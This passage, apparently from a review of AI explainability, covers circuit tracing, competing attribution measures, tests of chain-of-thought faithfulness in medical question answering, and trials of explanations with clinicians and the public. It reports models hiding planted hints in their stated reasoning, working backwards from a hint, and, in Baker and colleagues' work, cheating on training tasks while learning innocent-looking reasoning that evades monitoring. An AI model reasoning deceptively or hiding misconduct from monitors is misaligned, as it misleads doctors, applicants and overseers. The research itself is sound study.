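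Parallel routes also make interventions harder to interpret. The alarm still sounds when $h_2$ is switched off, even though that unit supplied half of the score. In language models, a second route may become active only after the first one fails. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they tested GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention components copied the name "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers disabled them, other components that had previously contributed little copied the name instead.

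If a crash investigator disables the pedestrian feature in a car's network and the network still brakes, she cannot conclude that the feature was irrelevant, because the network may have a second route to the same decision. She would have to disable combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A single chain from camera to brake would misrepresent a network with two routes, though it would be much easier to present in court.

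### What a short summary leaves out

Even a correct graph has to lose most of its detail before a person can read it. A diagram for a doctor or a judge might have six nodes, while Mazur and colleagues' graphs for features in the image stream start with a median of 10,356. Combining every occurrence of the same feature reduces this to between 900 and 1,000. Pruning then removes more than half, which still leaves roughly 400 nodes and over 27,000 connections.

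Each reduction can hide something. If a feature adds 3 to a result at one place in the image and subtracts 3 at another, combining the two gives 0, and the feature appears to have had no effect. Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence in each stream, so it may remove anything that matters only through many small effects. Mazur and colleagues report that their default pruning increases the average error in the graph's sums by about four percentage points.

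The largest contributor may also account for little of the total score. Suppose one feature adds 5 points toward refusing a loan and 20 others add 1 point each. A summary with only the first feature is accurate about the most important reason but leaves out 80% of the score. The same thing happens when a bank lists four inputs out of thirty. The bank could at least state what share of the score the listed reasons cover, so that the applicant would know whether fixing them was likely to be enough.

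### Choosing between rival measures

The tests can disagree, which makes them harder to use. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example. A model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. Removing the first input alone lowers the score by 12, and removing the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Three explanations each rank a different pair of inputs highest. The first measure in the table, infidelity, is the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict the effect of removing each input.

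| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the two inputs it ranks highest produce a score of only 1 by themselves. The measures disagree because they test different claims: that each input has a certain effect, that two inputs are enough to support the result, or that the result depends on those two inputs.

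Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in a refusal letter. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference between their scores using Shapley values, and reports the largest shares.

The first choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. The bank's researchers allow several, but their illustration uses someone at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval line, because the applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval. Comparing her with an excellent borrower might make her short credit history look like her biggest problem, even if many barely approved applicants had histories as short as hers.

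The second choice is how to treat inputs that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent loan enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two inputs 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payment and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two inputs would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either input named in the letter. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter wouldn't prompt her to check it.

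Ranking inputs by what happens when each one changes alone fails in the opposite situation, where either problem is enough to trigger the 4 points. If both are present, fixing one leaves the full penalty in place, so neither problem gets any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a formula that handles both cases. They ask whoever issues the explanation to state which measure they used and to justify it for the person who will rely on the result.

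## Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

A language model's written reason is easier to use than a list of scores, because a refused applicant can understand "your debts are too high for your income" without knowing about baselines or comparison groups. The reason can still be false, so researchers test it much as they test scores. They change something, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the model wrote.

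### Three ways to test a stated reason

One test inserts a hint. Researchers give the model a loan application twice, the second time with an added line such as "a colleague thinks we should refuse". If the model refuses only the second time, the hint probably made the difference, and a complete account of the decision would mention it. A simple measure is

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hint and mention it}}{\text{answers that switched to the hint}}$$

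In another test, researchers delete, corrupt or move a step in the model's reasoning, then let the model continue from the altered text. If the model still refuses her application after "her debts are high" becomes "her debts are low", that step probably didn't affect the decision.

The third test alters a fact in the case rather than the reasoning. Researchers might cut the applicant's debts from £20,000 to £2,000 and compare the effect on the decision with the weight given to debts in the stated reasoning. If that reasoning stresses her debts and never mentions her postcode, changing the debts should affect the decision and changing the postcode should not.

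A model can pass a test that changes its input and fail one that edits its written reasoning. Suppose the debts lead it to refuse before it writes anything, and it then writes that the debts were the reason. Changing the debts changes the decision, so the stated reason is true, but editing the text has no effect on the decision.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that each step in a faithful chain of thought must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the text must include every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they concede that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

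### Where the doubts came from

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. After they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12. Models can also ignore their own written mistakes. For example, a model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

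In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether newer models, which are trained to reason at length, acknowledge hints placed in their questions. The hints were lines such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Circuit tracing has shown what a model was doing in a few such cases. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but the trace showed that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of that size. The model gave this second explanation after it had answered, so there is even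 less reason to expect it to match the computation.

Many engineers still rely on a model's stated reasons. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and checked its classifications by hand for the high-stakes fields. They found that 217 papers relied on the chain of thought as a faithful account of the model's computation, including 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems.

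### Wrong hints in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. They added a line to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was right, the models chose that option at least 99% of the time. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

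| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost none |

The models are trained to follow instructions and may have treated the hint as reliable information from whoever wrote the question, so it is not very surprising that they followed it. It is more worrying that two of them did not mention the hint. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could sway a model in the same way, and a doctor who read the model's argument would see no sign that the letter had determined the answer. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others did, but a doctor who saw it mention the hint would at least know what to check.

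Afolabi and colleagues also repeated a version of the letter experiment, with three worked examples whose answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases and never mentioned the pattern. This omission isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because the pattern hardly influenced their answers. Newer models may be less prone to this kind of bias, or the questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

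### Removing the facts a model cites

In another experiment on the same 100 questions, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed. Only about 10% of steps were causal in any of the three models.

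Afolabi and colleagues also compared how often removing steps spoiled a right answer with how often it repaired a wrong one. For ChatGPT-5, the repair rate was 28 percentage points higher, and they conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. That is misleading, because the repair rate is based on only the 8 questions that ChatGPT-5 had answered incorrectly, while it had answered 92 correctly. Its overall accuracy fell by two points when steps were removed, so removing them did more harm than good. For the other two models, the difference between the rates could be chance.

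The 10% figure is also hard to interpret. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere. The second hospital's additive alarm sounds if either finding is present. For a patient with both, "raised lactate and low blood pressure" is an accurate explanation, yet this test would count neither finding as causal. A textbook case of a disease usually has several typical signs, and a model may use all of them without needing any particular one.

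Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models on 150 examination questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts.

In one question, a newborn girl had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the unusual facial features did not. Two of the other concepts were diagnoses the model had inferred, including DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Both counted as causal, though it is unclear what it means to remove an inferred diagnosis from the question.

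The proportion of causal concepts was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). It was also lower when a model answered more consistently over ten runs. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then make up plausible reasons. A less troubling explanation is that a model with several good clues will be right more often and will keep its answer when it loses one, while a model that is guessing may change its answer after almost any edit.

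Random variation could have a similar effect, because these models can answer differently even when the question stays the same. If the sampling settings were the same in both tests, it matters a great deal for some models:

| Model | Runs that departed from the usual answer, question unchanged | Concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
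| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |

Chance alone could account for nearly all the changes for OpenBioLLM, but only a small part of them for MedGemma. A hospital testing stated reasons this way should first ask the unaltered question many times to learn how much the answer varies on its own.

### Editing the reasoning and the patient

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the medical studies, covering 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 answers to altered versions. It applies both of the other tests, with 17 kinds of edit to the reasoning and 13 to the question.

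To test the reasoning, the researchers removed the model's answer, altered the steps before it and let the model continue. They cut the text in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped neighbouring steps. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher that way.

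These results show that the models could answer these questions without relying on the text, but not that they had ignored it the first time. The question was still available, so a model could solve it again from scratch. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same even though the edits changed twenty answers.

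Xu and colleagues tested this by reversing a clinical finding in a question, changing the severity or duration of a condition, or changing the patient's age or sex. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and named the same drug. For each edit, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The table gives averages for the 11 models with downloadable weights. One figure in each row is calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

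| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. They argue that a faithful chain should reflect a clinically important change even if the answer stays the same. But if a fact makes no difference to the answer, a short and faithful explanation might reasonably leave it out. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so many of the changed facts may not have mattered to the answer. The mountain sickness case is stronger evidence, because the model's text contradicted the question.

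The 16.6% looks more serious for a reasoning trail, because in these cases the answer changed after the edit but the text did not mention the changed fact. The clinicians also reviewed 75 altered questions on which a model had switched its answer, and both judged 10 of the switches harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient with signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex. If the written reasons left out age and sex, a doctor could not tell from them what had gone wrong.

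Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer, which they say is a weaker charge than "unfaithful". A decorative explanation might still be true. The 11 models in the table are small, with at most 14 billion weights. For the three commercial models, the researchers saved only the answers to the altered questions, so they could not check whether the reasoning reflected the edits.

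### Why good grades are not enough

In the Johannesburg hospital study, the models' scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning correlated at 0.85. Bassett and colleagues treat the quality of the reasoning as a proxy for interpretability, but a program with completely unfaithful explanations could produce an even higher correlation.

Suppose the first part of a program chooses a diagnosis, and the second part, which cannot affect that choice, writes a textbook argument for it. When the diagnosis is right, the argument cites the right disease and signs, and a grader gives both the diagnosis and the argument a 5. When the diagnosis is wrong, the argument supports the wrong disease, and both get a 2. The correlation between the two grades is 1, although the arguments contributed nothing to the diagnoses. A second program that reached the same diagnoses by reasoning in the same words would get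 the same grades.

The graders in this study did not see the patients' records, but even a perfect grader could not have determined from the text why the model wrote it. Jiang and colleagues explain that a checklist can verify only what a text contains, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention. Even then, they add, a changed answer does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

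Similar reasoning from two models is also little evidence that their answers are right. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) used a program to convert 750 diagnostic explanations into diagrams of findings, diagnoses and the links between them. Diagrams from two models were about as similar when both models were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). The similarity score mostly reflects the general shape of an argument, since diagrams with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466.

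Bolla and colleagues found that MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap is less striking given that even the most consistent model shared only about 13% of its concepts between repeated runs of the same question, perhaps because it worded them differently. A hospital can take agreement between two models as some evidence for a diagnosis, but this agreement reveals very little about either model's reasons.

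### What a missing hint proves

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. Their critics object to the hint tests in particular. Zaman and Srivastava warn that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first. If the model then finds that the symptoms fit B and explains how, every sentence of its explanation may be true and may have contributed to the answer. The explanation leaves out the hint, but any explanation short enough to read has to leave out some of what influenced the answer.

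How much an omission matters surely depends on whether the missing factor decided the case. When Afolabi and colleagues gave a correct hint, the models would have answered most questions correctly anyway, so omitting the hint from the explanation was a minor fault. Wrong hints turned most of the answers from right to wrong. An explanation that omits a wrong hint leaves out what a doctor most needs to know, even if everything else in it is true. Similarly, if a borrower was refused because a clerk's remark in her file said she seemed unreliable, she most needs to know about that remark.

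Critics also point out that the results depend on the classifier that decides whether a text counts as admitting the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in 100 cases. In 20, the text includes a statement that the model relied on the hint, and in another 30 it mentions the hint but includes a claim that the model checked it independently. A lenient classifier would give an admission rate of 50% and a strict one 20%. Afolabi and colleagues used a simple program to search for hint-related phrases, and they describe their rates as lower bounds because the program could miss subtle admissions. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, though the studies may have differed in more than their classifiers.

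A better classifier doesn't always change the overall result much. Xu and colleagues first checked whether the reasoning contained the new word from the edited question, then had a language model judge whether the reasoning reflected the new meaning. The second method agreed with human labels much better (0.75 against 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the decoupling rate only moved from 72.9% to 74.3%. Because the average was so stable, the word check would be fine for comparing models, but it was wrong about individual explanations too often to decide whether one patient's explanation is sound.

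Barez and colleagues accept that a low admission rate in hint tests reveals a fault, but a high one does not show that the other steps are causal or that the text is complete. They also acknowledge that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's answer could change merely because the text looks strange. They reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That seems right for a doctor who would act on a single explanation, but it is less convincing for an engineer who reads thousands of them to look for recurring faults.

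### Harder tasks and watchful readers

Most of these tests use questions that a model can answer without writing out any reasoning. When a task has too many dependent steps for one pass through the network, the model has to write out intermediate steps, so the text is more likely to show how it reached its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that chains of thought can be informative on hard tasks even when they fail tests of faithfulness.

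The medical studies only slightly support this. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, removing a cited concept changed MiniMax's answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% of the time on hard ones. But there were only 23 hard questions, and they were classed as hard because models often got them wrong, so guessing could explain much of the difference.

A model may also need to write out text without needing what the text says. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, which gave the network more computation before it answered. Other models that learned from corrupted reasoning steps did about as well as those that learned from correct ones. A model might therefore need to write a long text to reach a hard diagnosis, even if the reasoning in that text is false.

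A partly faithful text is enough for some purposes. A company that monitors its models for misconduct needs the text to reveal bad plans often enough to catch them, even if it omits some causes of the models' answers. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that chains of thought did reveal models cheating on their training tasks. When the researchers also rewarded the models for innocent-looking text, the models learned to produce it and cheat anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

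A bank could create the same problem by accident if it rewarded its model for explanations that never mention postcodes. The model might learn to leave postcodes out of its explanations while still using them in its decisions.

### Comparing the text with a circuit

All the medical tests treat the model as a closed box. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look inside it and compare the written steps with traced circuits. Tracing every word of a long text would take far too much computing, so their program first chooses a few words in each sentence. It looks for places where the model was unsure what to write next, using the entropy

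$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is only 0.06, and the program would probably skip that word.

The program then replaces each remaining candidate with another token and lets the model finish the sentence. It keeps the words whose replacement most changes the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions. In "her debts are high, so refuse", for example, it would be more likely to keep "high" than "her". For each sentence, it traces one small circuit from the chosen words, using the same kind of transcoder features that revealed "Texas" in the Dallas example.

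Next, a small neural network condenses the circuit for each sentence into a list of numbers. The program makes a second list for the sentence by averaging the model's internal values over all its words at one middle layer. A short conversion step makes the two lists comparable. The program then links the sentences of the explanation twice, once using the circuit lists and once using the averaged lists. Each time, it links every sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar numbers. The final score measures the distance between the two patterns of links, and a large distance suggests that the explanation is unfaithful.

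Shen and colleagues report that their method beat representative earlier detectors on four datasets and took less computation than tracing full circuits. The datasets label each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful according to observable signs, which don't establish what the model really did. The comparison is also indirect, because both lists come from the model's internal values and neither represents what a borrower would understand by "her debts are high". A large distance could mean that the sentence is false, or only that the small circuit missed part of the computation.

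The score covers the whole explanation, so the borrower could not use it to work out which sentence to dispute. A bank that runs its own model could still use the scores to decide which of a day's 1,000 refusals to investigate first. It could then change the debts or the postcode in those applications and see whether the decision changes.

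## Do explanations help people make or challenge decisions?

Even after the bank confirms that it refused an applicant because of her debts, it still has to tell her so in a way she can use. Researchers who study how people respond to explanations measure several effects that are easy to confuse. After reading an explanation, people may trust a decision more, and they may understand the model better, meaning they can predict what it would do in another case. A doctor who works with the model may make more accurate decisions, and a person affected by a decision may be better able to contest it. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a confident explanation supporting a wrong diagnosis could easily raise a doctor's trust and lower her accuracy.

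### Doctors with a biased assistant

United States regulators have asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, partly so that clinicians can notice when a model is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial of this idea in *JAMA*. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

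Each clinician saw two cases without help and six with a model's ratings. In three of those six, the ratings came from an ordinary model, and in the other three they came from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the model.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. Adding heat maps to the biased model raised accuracy by about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little or done slight harm, but the trial is fairly strong evidence that they did not restore all the accuracy lost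 to the biased model.

The heat maps did reflect the model's bias. In older patients, they highlighted bones outside the lungs because the model was using low bone density as a sign of age. But a bright patch over a collarbone doesn't show a doctor that the model has guessed the patient is over 80. Jabbour said the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations and heat maps on 85 doctors and medical students, who each assessed 80 chest X-rays with an assistant that was right 70% of the time. They saw only the suggested finding for 20 images, and for three other sets of 20 they also saw a heat map, a written explanation or both. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice. Adding a heat map reduced the problem, and the combination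 was the most useful of the explanations.

Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was. When the assistant was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while a good one persuaded them to agree. When the assistant was right, a poor explanation made them less likely to agree. These results suggest a practical reason to want faithful explanations, although the ratings did not measure faithfulness. A faithful account of bad reasoning will often look bad, which warns the doctor. A vendor that trains its model to write explanations that always sound medically sensible removes that warning.

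### What the explanation adds to the advice

Many studies compare people who have an AI's help with people who have none, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

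People working with AI outperformed people working alone by more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

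*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, has a similar problem. It found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. In one example, performance in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heat maps, but some or all of that gain could have come from the AI's diagnosis rather than from the heat maps.

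To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary only whether it is explained. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares 76 dermatologists' performance with plain advice and with explained advice. Explanations raised their average accuracy, giving equal weight to cases with and without melanoma, from 79.9% to 82.7%. This is a small effect by the usual standards (0.29 standard deviations), and while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

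Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help, with a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, with its five most likely diagnoses and short justifications, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

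However, asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the bare diagnosis. If every radiologist had copied the model, that one case would have accounted for 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this restriction removes the cases where the model's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

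They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but the evidence is rather weak. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare version 30.6% of the time. With the list of five, they followed a wrong top diagnosis 80% of the time. Each of these figures comes from a handful of cases.

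### Persuaded in both directions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 320 members of the public. Participants read a table of facts about a student or an adult and judged whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

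The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. If $a$ is how often people follow correct advice and $b$ is how often they follow wrong advice, then for a yes-or-no question and a model that is right 70% of the time,

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,(1-b)$$

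Suppose an explanation raises $a$ by 3 percentage points and $b$ by 7. The first change adds 2.1 points to accuracy and the second subtracts 2.1, so people rely on the model more but are right as often as before.

A better understanding of the model may not change people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw scores, but were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. Explanations may still help people understand a document. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that groups of non-experts interpreting radiology reports matched the experts' answers more often when they had explanations.

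An explanation can also raise people's confidence without making their answers more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people worked out the missing panel in patterns of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence at the same three stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81.

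### When the reader can check

Cohen and colleagues found a very different result with questions from the American law school entrance test. Each question gives a short text and asks what follows from it. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20. Each person answered ten questions with advice that was right on six and wrong on four.

| Support | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
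|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. They followed good advice more often and also corrected bad advice more often, which the explanations in the income and student experiment did not achieve. This is probably because the text contains everything a reader needs to check each step of a logical argument, whereas a table about a student doesn't show whether he passed. The groups were small, though, and the puzzles and law questions used different AI models, so the kind of task may not account for the whole difference. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

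Checking also has to be quick. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdict on factual claims or do more research. The documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Participants used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. They tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the documents if they trusted it less. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, the sources were links to outside pages, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

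For a hospital, this suggests that "raised lactate, 4.1, sample taken at 09:40" is more useful than a paragraph about why raised lactate is dangerous. A nurse can look up the sample in seconds and may notice that it belongs to another patient. A refused borrower can check the facts even more easily, because she knows her own income and debts. None of the trials above put a wrong entry in a record, so the size of this benefit is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Kayser and colleagues, whose participants caught more of the assistant's errors when its explanation contained mistakes they could recognise. The biased model's heat maps also showed a problem, but clinicians had to work out for themselves that a highlighted bone meant the model was using the patient's age.

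Developers can make better use of that kind of clue because they can compare many heat maps and rerun the model. The evidence for this comes mostly from case studies rather than trials. One such study involved the text classifier that turned out to rely on message headers.

### Is the design to blame?

Many researchers blame disappointing trials on the explanations people were given. Jabbour says that much work remains to develop tools that clinicians can understand. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can reduce it or have no effect. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review that covers 20 papers on explanations, reports that some explanations slowed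 people down and that seeing several kinds at once took more mental effort.

This reply is partly right. The law-test experiment shows that an explanation can help a lot when it suits the task, and a coarse heat map is a poor way to show that a model relies on age. But the heat maps in the Michigan trial were of a common type, so the result matters to hospitals that now use similar ones. Better wording doesn't reliably fix the problem either, since the fluent explanations in the study by Kayser and colleagues increased over-reliance. If every failed trial counts as evidence of bad design, no trial could show that explanations don't work. Designers should say in advance which errors their explanation will help people catch, and then measure whether it does.

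Trust is a poor substitute for that measurement. In the medical imaging review, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. In one study, trust fell because the explanations located disease poorly, and that reaction was probably sensible.

### Fewer appeals

People who are subject to a decision are in a different position from doctors, because they usually can't overrule the model. They can only accept the result or challenge it. In a 2026 study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the results on seven-point scales:

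| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to people feeling that the process was fair. Perceived respect was the strongest factor and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and a more interpretable ruling narrow the gap.

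Courts could reasonably welcome this. People who lose a case deserve to understand why, and pointless appeals waste their time and money. But the participants in Dublin's study reacted to an imaginary ruling and could not check whether the explanation was true. If an explanation works mainly by making people feel respected, a false one might work just as well. A court or bank could then reduce complaints by adding a polite, plausible paragraph to every decision, and a language model can write one that doesn't describe what determined its answer.

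Whether fewer appeals are a good result depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 600 people appeal: 60% of those who were wrongly ruled against and 60% of the rest. With explanations, the total falls to 450. If the explanations reassure both groups equally, 45 of the wronged people appeal instead of 60, so 15 more wrong rulings go unchallenged. If the explanations help people recognise errors, the 450 might instead include 80 wronged people and 370 others. The average intention to appeal would be the same in both cases, so a study that measures only that average can't show which one occurred.

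*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two separate reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. The Dublin study offers evidence about feelings of respect but none about errors. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that explanations should help people challenge decisions made about them, which requires justifications as well as descriptions of how the system works.

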